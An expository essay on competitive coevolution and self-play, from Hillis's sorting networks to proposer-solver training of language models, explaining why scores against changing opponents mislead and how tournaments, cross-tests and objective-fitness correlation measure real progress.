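# Failures of Competitive Coevolution and the Oversight of Open-Ended AI Training

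## How training against adapting opponents works

Competitive coevolution is a family of methods for training computer programs against opponents that are also learning. Two or more agents, or populations of agents, adapt at the same time, and each agent's score depends on how it does against the others. Since about 1990, researchers have used the approach to design sorting procedures, steer robots that chase one another, and play backgammon and poker. More recently, they have used it to train language models on problems that the models write for themselves. The approach is attractive because the opponents supply a curriculum, so nobody has to design one. But a score against changing opponents is hard to interpret, and somebody has to decide, while the run is using up its budget, whether it is making progress.

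### Evolution with a fixed score

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate designs, each encoded as a string of numbers. In each generation, the program builds every candidate from its string, gives it a score (its fitness) and discards the low scorers. It then splices together strings from pairs of survivors and changes a few numbers at random to produce new strings, which replace the old ones. The method requires only a score and a lot of computing, so nobody needs to understand why a design is good.

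The best-known early case of coevolution began as an ordinary run of this kind. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a list of instructions, the same for every input, such as "compare the items in positions 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". The aim is to sort any input with as few comparisons as possible. For sixteen items, mathematicians had reduced the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and it was still 60 when Hillis wrote.

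Hillis's population held 65,536 networks laid out on a grid. In each generation the program scored every network by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, kept the better half, mated neighbours on the grid and mutated about one site in a thousand. The run did not start from nothing. Most of the good known networks open with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis gave those to the whole initial population. Even so, after as many as 5,000 generations the best network needed 65 comparisons, which only matched the figure from 1962. (Some later accounts give 64. Hillis's own paper has 65.)

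He blamed two problems. The population settled early on a local optimum, a decent design that could be improved only by going through worse ones first. Also, after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the results no longer showed which networks were better.

### Letting the tests evolve too

Hillis's remedy was to evolve the tests as a second population. He called the networks "hosts" and the tests "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 input lists that sat at one spot on the same grid as the hosts. A host's score now depended on how well it sorted the lists at its spot, and a parasite's score was the number of its lists that the host failed to sort. Parasites went through the same selection, splicing and mutation as hosts, so lists that exposed flaws spread and replaced those that every host could sort.

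The best network evolved with parasites needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. Parasites also reduced the computation per generation, because a few targeted tests replaced many random ones. The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Hillis reported the best network from each method but no averages over repeated runs, and *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) criticizes his paper for lacking proper measurement and comparisons between settings.

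Noble's university lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, list three general benefits that people hoped to gain from training against adapting opponents: a reachable target, a relevant target and a moving target. The target is reachable if the opponents are about as strong as the learner, so that the learner sometimes wins (a beginner learns little from losing every game to a grandmaster). It is relevant if the tests concentrate on the current learners' actual weaknesses. It moves because, once many networks share the same flawed design, parasites gain most by exploiting that flaw, and the design stops doing well. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, uses tennis to illustrate a further, practical benefit. Anyone can see who won a tennis match, even though writing a formula for tennis ability is close to hopeless.

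Noble's slides add the word "supposedly", and biology gives reason for it. In 1979 Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one lineage, say a predator, provokes a counter-adaptation in another, which provokes a further one in the first. They then asked how such a race ends, and listed four possibilities:

- One side drives the other to extinction. Training runs usually hold population sizes constant, so nothing dies out, but one side can become so strong that every contest has the same result and the scores stop separating good from bad (disengagement).
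- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own. A network that sorts every possible input would do this to the parasites, and here it is what the engineer wants.
- Both sides reach a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees may have done. For bees this is no failure. For an engineer it can mean two mediocre populations that have no reason to change.
- The race has no stable end and cycles, with the same strategies coming back again and again.

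Only one of these four outcomes is clearly what an engineer wants, and even then the right side has to win. The others also occur in practice. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares training methods for simulated predators and prey, early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in the cycle.

### Subjective and objective fitness

Scores can look good in any of the four endings because they measure subjective fitness, which depends on the current opponents or tests. Objective fitness is quality on a fixed standard outside the training process. For one of Hillis's hosts, subjective fitness was its success on the 10 to 20 lists at its grid position, and objective fitness was its success on all possible inputs.

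Hillis worked on a problem whose solutions can be tested completely. A sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so a full test of a network with sixteen inputs takes 2^16, or 65,536, sequences. Cartlidge reports that Hillis tracked progress by running the top network of each generation through the complete set. Very few domains allow this. In poker, for example, no finite list of opponents is enough to establish who is a good player.

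Without such an examination, the two kinds of fitness can diverge and even move in opposite directions. Noble describes a toy model by Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack in which each individual is a list of numbers and the objective is to have high ones. In one version, the program compares two individuals on the dimension where they are closest, and the higher number there wins. With two numbers per individual and their total as objective fitness, an initial champion (4, 5) has a fitness of 9. A challenger (1, 6) is closest to it on the second number and wins 6 to 5, although its total is only 7. Then (2, 4) beats (1, 6) on the first number, 2 to 1, and the champion's total falls to 6. The original (4, 5) would beat (2, 4), so the relation is also intransitive, like rock-paper-scissors.

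An overseer who watched only the contests would have seen two successful challengers in a row. The usual chart of average fitness over time doesn't reliably show progress either. As Cartlidge points out, fitness at generation 100 and fitness at generation 0 measure different things, because the opponents differ. A rising line for the hosts may mean that the hosts have improved, that the parasites have got worse, or that both have got worse but the parasites have declined faster. A flat line may mean that both sides are improving at the same rate or that both have stopped improving.

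This is the central difficulty in overseeing a run, and it arises because coevolution's appeal is that it can work where nobody has an objective measure. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, observe that this benefit comes "at the expense of accountability", since nothing external remains to measure the algorithm against. Cartlidge argues that choosing an effective fixed set of test opponents is the same problem as writing the fitness function that coevolution was supposed to make unnecessary. He also insists that researchers decide beforehand whether their project has an objective standard. If it has none, they have no grounds for calling the results disappointing. That seems right, especially for an expensive run.

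### From populations to self-play

Most current work replaces evolution with reinforcement learning. The learner receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters to make actions that earned more than usual more likely. Researchers call the learner's rule for choosing actions its policy. The opponents can still adapt, and scores have the same problem as they do in evolution.

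In self-play, a single learner replaces the two populations and trains against copies, past versions or other roles of itself. Pollack and Blair built a very simple example for backgammon. Their initial champion was a neural network with 4,000 parameters, all set to zero. They played it against a slightly mutated challenger, changed the champion's parameters if the challenger won, and repeated. To their surprise, this worked fairly well. Cartlidge notes a suspicion that backgammon's dice and reversibility helped, and when he wrote, coevolution had produced less impressive results in other games.

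*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the value of self-play with a thought experiment about Go. A solitary player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the solution is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that has occupied millions of people for millennia. Each time one player's strategy changes, the best reply changes too, so the other player has a new problem to solve. The paper calls the resulting sequence of challenges, which the adapting agents produce themselves, an autocurriculum. Self-play also provides opponents of roughly the right strength, because they are past versions of the learner.

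An autocurriculum, the sequence of challenges that adapting opponents create for each other, does not necessarily lead to better play. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the sequence can cycle forever, with each new champion rediscovering an old strategy. The same can happen in a more complex game if a learner forgets how to beat earlier versions of itself.

### One step of a proposer-solver loop

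Language models have no natural opponent in mathematics or programming, but a proposer-solver loop can give them an examiner. One role writes tasks and the other attempts them, which is close to Hillis's parasites and hosts. By 2026 this counted as ordinary self-play. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents.

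*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains a language model to reason without questions collected by people. Before it, the usual way to train reasoning was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which people collect questions with known answers and the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer matches. In the new system, a single model both writes the questions and answers them, and a Python interpreter does the checking.

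At the start of a step, the training program shows the model, acting as the proposer, some earlier tasks from a store and prompts it for a different one. The model writes a short program and an input for that program. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first element of the result, and the input is [4, 7, 9].

The interpreter then checks the proposal. It runs the program to see that it returns something without an error, rejects it if it uses certain risky software packages, and runs it again to check that the output stays the same. In the example, the output is [7, 4], which becomes the answer key, so nobody has to supply one. A filter that decides what enters the training data is called a gate. Every valid task goes into the store, whatever reward it later earns, so it can serve as an example for future proposals.

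Next the solver gets part of the task and has to work out the rest. In one type of task, it gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that fits, and any input that produces [7, 4] counts as correct. In the third, it gets several input-output pairs with a short description and has to write a program, which the interpreter tests on pairs that were not given to the solver.

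To judge how hard a task is, the system has the solver attempt it n times and takes the share of correct attempts, r̄. The rewards are:

- for the solver, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not;
- for the proposer, 1 − r̄, except that it gets 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1.

(A penalty for bad responses modifies both: a wrong but well-formatted response gets −0.5, and one with formatting errors gets −1.)

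With eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right twice, and 0.25 for one that it gets right six times. It receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right, whereas Hillis's parasites scored highest when the host failed everything. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, for a task that the solver gets right exactly once. This pushes the proposer towards tasks at the limit of what the solver can do, where a lucky guess and a real success look the same.

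Finally, the training procedure updates the model. Rewards for proposing and solving are not directly comparable, nor are rewards for the three types of task, so the procedure compares each reward only with others from the same role and task type. It subtracts that group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Then it adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely. Because both roles use the same parameters, each update changes both the proposer and the solver.

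Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task by hand, a trivial program that returns its own input. They then tested the trained models on public coding and mathematics benchmarks that were not used in training. For a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised for code, the mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 and the coding average from 56.6 to 61.6. These are gains in objective fitness, at least as measured by these benchmarks, and they are large for a system that set all its own exercises. The "zero" in the name refers to the reasoning tasks, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code before the loop began.

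The interpreter determines whether an answer is correct, but not whether a task is worth solving, and the solver's success rate remains a subjective score. That rate can stay near one half for weeks either because the proposer writes harder tasks as the solver improves or because both have stopped learning. Chen and colleagues find that, across the field, self-training works where a program can check the answers and degrades where it cannot.

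### The questions an overseer has to answer

The overseer cannot tell from the rewards inside the loop whether the run is improving, and so needs a comparison in which one side stays fixed, such as the benchmarks in the *Absolute Zero* experiments or Hillis's full set of inputs.

A model's average score can hide which skills are improving and which are getting worse. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general version of the seven-billion-parameter model, its score rose on most benchmarks but fell from 73.2 to 71.3 on HumanEval+, a standard test of writing short programs. Some changes may not show up on any capability test. When the researchers applied the same procedure to Llama-3.1-8B, it occasionally produced chains of reasoning that they reported as a safety concern.

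Models of different sizes can improve at different rates. In the same experiments, a three-billion-parameter model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps on tasks like those it had practised, while models with seven and fourteen billion parameters kept improving. A single test at the end would have missed this difference, and an overseer who based the testing schedule on the small model would have tested the larger ones too rarely.

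The search for a sorting network has a natural stopping point, because anyone can check whether the network sorts every input and count its comparisons. A proposer-solver loop has no such point, since it can always generate another task. The people running it therefore have to choose when to stop, preferably before they see any encouraging results.

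## Measuring progress when the opponents also change

A falling training score is as ambiguous as the rising and flat scores in experiments like Hillis's, because predators that have become faster will still catch fewer prey if the prey have sped up even more. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call charts of such relative scores "effectively meaningless".

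To measure progress, people running a simulation can do what biologists cannot and test today's predator against stored prey from a hundred generations ago. What they learn depends on which old opponents they choose.

### Progress against whom

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on simulated evolution, traced much of the confusion about coevolution to the use of one word, "progress", for three different things. *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) repeats the distinction. To say that one individual is better than another, we need a set of opponents for both of them to face and a rule for combining the results, such as the average score. A run makes progress if newer individuals do better than their ancestors, and the kind of progress depends on the set:

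- local progress, if both face the current opponents;
- historical progress, if both face every opponent that the run has produced so far;
- global progress, if both face all possible opponents.

None of these means that the newer individual beats its ancestor in a direct match. Miconi explains why with an example in which individual A defeats everyone except Z, and Z defeats only A. Few people would want a training run to end with Z, even though Z beats A.

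Selection rewards only local progress, because only current opponents affect who reproduces. An archive of past opponents can enforce historical progress by putting them back into the contests, but nothing similar can enforce global progress, which would require opponents nobody has met yet. Early researchers tended to assume that local progress adds up to historical progress, and historical to global. Miconi reports a proof by Sevan Ficici that historical progress can fail to produce global progress even under ideal conditions. If solutions are judged by their average score, a run that never discards an opponent and always improves against the whole collection can still move away from the best overall solution, at least for a time. Ficici also proved that historical progress does lead to global progress if the goal is a Nash equilibrium (a mix of strategies against which no other strategy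 does better), but only if the run keeps every opponent and tests against all of them, which soon takes too much computation.

An overseer nearly always cares about global progress. Nobody can measure it directly except in very small problems, so practical tests either measure historical progress instead or estimate global progress from a sample.

### Replaying a run against its own history

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the simplest test in 1995, for simulated pursuers and evaders. They called it CIAO, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". It works like this:

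1. During training, save the best individual of every generation in both populations.
2. After the run, set the champion of population A from generation g against the champions of population B from generation g, generation g − 1 and so on, back to the start.
3. Do this for every g, and draw each result as a cell in a grid, shaded by how decisively A won.

The cells form a triangle, so a run of N generations needs N(N + 1)/2 contests, or 5,050 for 100 generations. If progress is steady, the shading changes smoothly with the opponent's age, because older opponents lose more heavily. If the populations cycle regularly, diagonal bands appear, because a champion beats opponents from a few generations back, loses to somewhat older ones and beats even older ones. CIAO can show only historical progress, because every opponent in the test has already appeared in the run.

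Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used an extension called the master tournament, in which each generation's champion meets the opposing champions of all generations, including later ones. It needs the same saved champions and N² contests, or 10,000 for 100 generations. Training took 200,000 contests, because each of the two populations had 100 robots and every robot fought ten contests per generation, so the tournament added 5 per cent. But the number of tournament contests grows with the square of the number of generations, and a run of 1,000 generations with the same settings would need a tournament half as large as the training.

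The tournament scores, averaged over ten runs, did not rise in 100 generations. In the best run, they rose for a while and then dropped suddenly, more than once. These rises and drops came at different times in different runs, so they did not show in the average.

For longer runs, Miconi and Channon suggest in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* using only every tenth champion. This cut the tournament for their 500-generation runs from 250,000 contests to 2,500. They argue that the sampled grid loses mainly short-term detail and is easier to read. That holds for slow trends, but a cycle of about ten generations could disappear completely because every sample would catch it at the same phase.

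Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen proposed a test that takes less computation, the dominance tournament. The first champion counts as dominant, and a later one joins the list of dominant champions only if it defeats everyone already on it, so each newcomer plays only a few contests. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), they object that if A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and B defeats 498, the master tournament ranks A higher even if B beats A directly. Miconi's example of A and Z suggests that this ranking is often right. The dominance tournament does guard against a Z, which would have to beat the whole list, but it discards most of the information about the champions between one dominant champion and the next.

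In proposer-solver training, the equivalent is to save the solver at regular intervals, along with the tasks the proposer wrote around each of those times, and then run every saved solver on every saved batch of tasks. Judging the proposer from these results takes more care, because a system like *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer no reward for a task that the solver always fails. A batch that every solver fails is therefore not a success for the proposer.

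### A five-generation example

Suppose a run lasts five generations and each pair of champions plays ten contests. The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows how many contests population A's champion won, and B's champion won the rest.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | A's total of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| A2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| A3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 25 |
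| A4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| A5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 35 |

The diagonal from A1–B1 to A5–B5 holds the contests between champions of the same generation, and every cell on it is 5. This is roughly what an overseer sees during training. Yet on each side, the first champion wins 15 of its 50 contests and the fifth wins 35, so both sides have made steady historical progress at the same rate. The cells on and below the diagonal are A's CIAO triangle. Along the bottom row, A5 wins 5 contests against its contemporary, then 6, 7, 8 and 9 as the opponents get older.

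Now change the entries so that each champion beats the opponent of the previous generation 8 to 2, draws with the one before that, and loses 2 to 8 to the one from three generations back:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | A's total of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| A2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| A3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| A4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 22 |
| A5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 25 |

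The run has gone round in a circle in four generations. The row for A5 is identical to the row for A1, the totals have no trend, and the 8s and 2s lie along diagonal bands. The diagonal has not changed, and each new champion still easily beats the opponent just before it, so each generation still seems to improve on the last. Giving each champion a single rating, as in chess, would hide the circle, because single ratings can only rank the champions in one order from weakest to strongest.

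For a stall, go back to the first table and let both sides stop learning after generation 3:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | A's total of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| A2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 23 |
| A3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| A4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| A5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

Again the training score is 5 throughout. The last three rows are identical, and so are the last three columns, which leaves a block of 5s in the corner. The table doesn't show why the two sides stalled. They may have found the best strategies there are, or be stuck with poor ones.

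Real tables are noisier. A champion with an even chance in every contest will win at least seven of ten about one time in six, so a single cell is weak evidence. Totals and patterns across many cells are more reliable. Nolfi and Floreano ran only one contest per cell. In their best run of the basic experiment, the wins were scattered over the grid, with no visible difference between the half where the predators were newer and the half where the prey were newer.

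Careful study of such a grid can also reveal particular accidents. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, which competed for control of a cube. In one run, the eleventh sampled champion of one population could defeat every sampled champion of the other, including later ones. Its population still replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a creature that could beat the replacement, and took the lead. CIAO would have missed how good the discarded champion was, because its triangle leaves out later opponents. An overseer who had saved only the final champions would have had no record of it.

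### Tartan plots

Cartlidge and Bullock tested whether people can trust the patterns in a CIAO plot. They used rock-paper-scissors, where they knew cycling should occur, and coevolved two populations for 256 generations under three conditions.

In the first, each player consisted of three numbers, its chances of playing rock, paper and scissors. Small mutations made small changes in behaviour, and the populations chased each other round the three moves about once every 40 generations. The plot had the expected diagonal bands, which became striking after some image processing.

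In the second, the players were small machines that chose each move according to the opponent's previous one. Mutations now tended either to leave behaviour unchanged or to change it abruptly. A population might go a long time without the right counter-move and then switch to it at once. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a pattern of rectangles and stripes that Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan.

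In the third, they kept the machines but switched off selection, so every player had the same chance of reproducing whatever its score. The populations drifted at random, and the plot was again tartan.

So a tartan plot may mean irregular cycling or no adaptation at all. Of 22 CIAO plots in published papers, Cartlidge and Bullock counted 10 that were tartan, 8 that had the smooth shading of progress and 4 that showed no sign of progress. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, and they may have been right, but the plots were not enough to establish it.

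In this case, a second test distinguished cycling from random drift. Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which the best player in population B mostly played rock, and every generation in which the best player in A mostly played paper, which beats rock. With the cycling machines, A's paper always followed B's rock, although on two of eight occasions A turned to paper without B turning to rock first. Under random drift, the marks came in no particular order, and B's behaviour did not help predict A's. The plot of wins and losses lacks this information because it omits the players' moves.

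The drawback is that someone has to know which behaviours to mark. Rock-paper-scissors has only three, but in a proposer-solver run an overseer might track types of task or recurring tricks in the solutions, and would have to guess in advance which ones matter. Cartlidge and Bullock describe only one representative run for each condition, so they show that the ambiguity exists but not how often it would mislead a careful reader.

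### Opponents from separate runs

Researchers disagree about whether a master tournament measures global progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, argue that it does, as well as measuring historical progress, because each champion also meets future opponents, which it never trained against. Miconi thinks this claim is too strong because future opponents descend from past ones and so are not independent of the champion's training. He compares the practice to the mistake of testing a statistical model on the data used to fit it, since half of the tournament's opponents are the training set and the other half derive from it. Miconi's argument is more convincing, though he concedes that a very large improvement within one run, such as going from beating nobody to beating everybody, is some evidence of global progress.

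Miconi's alternative is a cross-test, in which researchers train several runs from different random starting points, save champions from each at regular intervals, and test every run's champions against those of the others. These opponents had no part in each other's training. With N runs and k champions from each, the number of contests grows as (kN)²/2, so ten runs with 50 champions apiece take about 125,000. The additional training runs usually take more compute than the contests, but Miconi found that even two were informative.

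He used two runs of the cube-grabbing creatures, with two populations in each and 50 sampled champions per population, so every champion faced 150 others. Several champions in one population had perfect records within their own run. On the cross-test, two of them defeated nearly all 150 opponents, but others scored much lower. In the other run, one population also included champions with perfect records within the run. After the early generations, all of that population's champions did much worse on the cross-test than those of a population in which no champion had a perfect record. Their opponents within the run had been weak, which could not be seen from either matrix alone.

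In the invented example, suppose the five A champions from the first table each play 50 contests against champions from another run and win 14, 22, 31, 24 and 15. Although the A champions improved every generation within their own run, their results against outside opponents peaked at generation 3, so A3 is the one to keep.

Nolfi and Floreano had a similar result. When they trained robots against opponents drawn from the whole archive, the tournament curves rose more than they had with recent opponents only. In one version of the experiment, where the prey had cameras, they then set the best robots from the two methods against each other. The robots trained with the archive did no better, and if anything did worse. Results varied a lot between repeated runs, so this only weakly suggests that the archive did harm, but it is good evidence that robots with a better tournament curve are not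 necessarily better robots.

Playing all the champions from one training method against all the champions from another can also give a misleading comparison. A method that is always mediocre can beat one that starts badly and ends up excellent, because the second method's early losses lower its average. Miconi therefore matches champions that have used the same amount of computing and reports the result at each stage.

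A cross-test still covers only some of the possible opponents. Because the runs share a simulator, a scoring rule and a learning algorithm, they may all miss the same strategies. The overlap is probably greater for language models, since two self-play runs that start from the same pretrained model begin with the same knowledge and gaps.

### Checking the score against an outside standard

Where an objective standard exists, we can measure how well the contests stand in for it. De Jong (2007) proposed using the objective fitness correlation, which is the correlation between the subjective and objective fitness of the individuals in a population. Suppose that four sorting networks like those in Hillis's experiment sort 9, 7, 5 and 3 of their ten local lists, and succeed on 60, 70, 50 and 40 per cent of all possible inputs. The correlation is 0.8, so selection mostly favours the better networks,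 though the second-best scores higher than the best. If the percentages were 40, 50, 70 and 60, the correlation would be −0.8, and selection would mostly favour the worse networks.

De Jong found that the correlation changes substantially during a run and is high in periods when the algorithm raises objective quality. Tracking it throughout the run is more useful than a single check at the end, because it indicates when the contests have stopped rewarding objective quality.

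Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, applied the measure to a problem chosen for its small size. The task is to find a rule by which a row of nine cells, each 0 or 1, can determine which value is in the majority. What each cell does depends only on its own value and those of two neighbours on either side. There are 2^9, or 512, possible starting rows, so a computer can test every candidate rule on all of them. They coevolved 100 rules with 64 test rows and compared four ways of scoring. They also ran ordinary evolution with all 512 tests as a baseline.

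For the same number of contests, all four forms of coevolution found better rules than the baseline, especially early on. The best method of scoring test rows gave a row credit for distinguishing good rules from bad ones, and more credit if few other rows could make the same distinction. Much the same methods did well on the correlation as on objective fitness. The reported p-values, some below 10^−60, are far too small because the statistical tests treat successive generations of the same ten runs as separate evidence. The ordering of the methods may well be right, but ten runs are too few to establish it with that much certainty. In single runs the correlation was sometimes negative for a few generations, and averaging over ten runs removed these dips.

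The measure needs objective fitness as one of its inputs, so it cannot be calculated where objective fitness is unknown. If objective fitness is quick to compute, one could train on it directly. The measure is therefore most useful for choosing a scoring method on a small problem before using that method on a large one, or for occasional checks when the full test is possible but too slow to run every generation. A public benchmark can replace the objective standard, but then a high correlation shows only that the contests agree with the benchmark, and the check fails once nearly every individual passes the benchmark.

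Progress in self-play with a language model is also harder to measure because there is usually one learner and no population to compare. The overseer has only a series of saved versions, each with a training score and a benchmark score. If both scores rise steadily over time, they will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. It is safer to correlate the changes in the scores from one saved version to the next.

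## Cycling and forgetting

A training run can return to where it started even though every new version beat the one it replaced. One cause is intransitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Another is forgetting, where the learner loses a skill because it doesn't need that skill against any of its current opponents. The two can look the same to an observer, but they call for different responses.

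### A game with two numbers

The toy model of falling totals described earlier is one of three "number games" that Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, invented to study coevolution without the complications of a real task. Because only the number with the smaller gap counts, its three players form a loop:

| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Result |
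|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 6) against B (4, 5) | 3 | 1 | A wins, 6 to 5 |
| B (4, 5) against C (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | B wins, 5 to 4 |
| C (2, 4) against A (1, 6) | 1 | 2 | C wins, 2 to 1 |

A run can cycle from B to A to C and back to B forever, with each new player beating the one it replaces. The rule is reasonable in that a player with both numbers higher always wins, so a result can mislead only when each player is higher on one number. According to Noble, the contests in one of Watson and Pollack's experiments drove objective fitness down, and random drift could not explain the decline.

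But intransitivity does not always ruin a run. Funes and Pujals's *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution* analyses a very simple learner in the same game. The learner holds one player, makes a small random change to both of its numbers, and keeps the mutant if it beats its parent. A mutant wins if the smaller of its two changes is an increase. Half of all mutations win, but in half of those the other number falls by more, so the total drops. An accepted mutant is therefore as likely to be worse than its parent as better.

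Yet Funes and Pujals proved that this learner makes steady progress, because the gains are larger than the losses. If mutations are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, an accepted mutation adds about 0.25 to the total on average, which is about 40 per cent of the 0.6 it adds in a game that compares totals directly.

The proof also covers other games of this type, where the outcome depends on the average direction of all winning mutations. If these directions cancel out exactly, the learner wanders at random. If the average points towards players that lose to the starting one, the run goes steadily the wrong way, and early versions end up beating nearly all later ones. Choosing the best of many mutants in a tournament can correct a run that is heading the wrong way, but not one in which the directions cancel. The proof assumes that the same mutations win wherever the learner is, which is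 rarely true of real tasks. Still, finding a few loops is not enough reason to stop a run, because the overseer also needs to know whether the wins produce overall progress.

### Why rock-paper-scissors populations circle

In rock-paper-scissors they add up to nothing. Suppose a large population contains shares r, p and s of players who always choose rock, paper and scissors, and that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The replicator equation describes how the shares change if each strategy spreads according to how much better than average it does:

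dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ is its average payoff and f̄ is the average over the whole population. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its payoff is s − p. The population average is zero, because every win is somebody else's loss. This gives

- dr/dt = r(s − p)
- dp/dt = p(r − s)
- ds/dt = s(p − r)

The population is at equilibrium when a third of it plays each of rock, paper and scissors. If instead half plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others, rock holds steady for a moment while paper grows and scissors shrinks. The extra paper then reduces rock's share, which lets scissors recover, and the cycle continues.

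The population never spirals into the equilibrium because the product r × p × s cannot change. The three growth rates, s − p, r − s and p − r, always sum to zero, so a proportional gain in one share is always offset by proportional losses in the others. The product is 1/27 at equilibrium but starts at 1/32 in the example, so the population stays on the closed curve of points where the product is 1/32. Each strategy's share averages one third over a full lap of the curve, even though the population is not at equilibrium in any single generation.

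Updating the population in steps, as a computer does, makes the cycling worse. If each share is multiplied by one plus its payoff, the first step changes the example to 0.5 rock, 0.3125 paper and 0.1875 scissors, and the product of the shares falls from 0.031 to 0.029. It keeps falling at every later step because three unequal multipliers that average 1 always multiply to less than 1. The circle widens until one strategy is very rare. In a finite population, that strategy may die out and have to be rediscovered.

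Shi, Xie and Li (2025) point out in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* that mutation can damp these swings or sustain them, and warn that a strong strategy can look weak if assessed at a bad point in the cycle. In their tests on rock-paper-scissors, a plain evolution strategy finished slightly further from the equilibrium than it began. A gradient method that corrects each step using the previous one finished almost exactly at the equilibrium, but when the game had 100 strategies instead of three, it got no closer than its starting point.

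### The robots that kept changing their minds

Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey robots are an early case in which researchers could identify the strategies in the cycle. The robots' tournament scores did not rise over 100 generations. Both were simulated versions of the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in an arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera and won if it touched the prey within the equivalent of 50 seconds. The prey could drive twice as fast, but it sensed only objects within three or four centimetres and had blind spots at the rear.

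The two sides went round like this:

1. Predators chase. This works against prey that wait near a wall, because they often notice the predator too late.
2. Prey start driving fast all the time, and the slower predators cannot catch them.
3. Predators stop chasing and wait for the prey to come close.
4. Prey go back to sitting still, which is safe against a predator that waits. Chasing then pays again.

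All ten runs cycled between these types of behaviour. In the best run, prey took up fast driving at generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98. Predators started waiting at generation 10, stopped after 28 generations, and started again at generation 57. The prey usually switched first.

These categories depend partly on the researchers' choices. Nolfi and Floreano plotted behaviour by average speed and average distance from the opponent, and said that their choice of these measures was subjective. On that plot, the prey fell into two distinct groups, while the predators were spread along a continuum between chasing and waiting.

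### Losing a skill that nobody tests

A learner forgets when it loses an old skill that it could have kept alongside the new one. A rock player who switches to paper has not forgotten anything, because no single choice beats everything. If no current opponent uses a certain attack, a mutation that damages the defence against it does not reduce fitness and can spread. In a neural network, training on other things can overwrite the parameters that the defence relied on. When the attack comes back, the learner has to learn the defence again.

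One way to distinguish forgetting from an intransitive game is to train a single player against all the opponents in the loop at once. If that player beats them all, the loop came from forgetting that could have been avoided. If repeated attempts fail, the game is probably intransitive, although the learner may be too small to represent a general solution.

Nolfi and Floreano's prey came close to such a player. In the best run, some of them drove in circles while waiting and sped off as soon as they sensed the predator, which should have worked against both chasing and waiting. This strategy sometimes failed because of the blind spots, and the population did not keep it. A companion paper, *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, suggests a further reason it was lost. The mixed strategy may have done slightly worse against each type of predator than the pure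 strategy suited to that type, so selection turned it back into whichever pure strategy currently worked. A run that rewards only current results can therefore lose a general solution.

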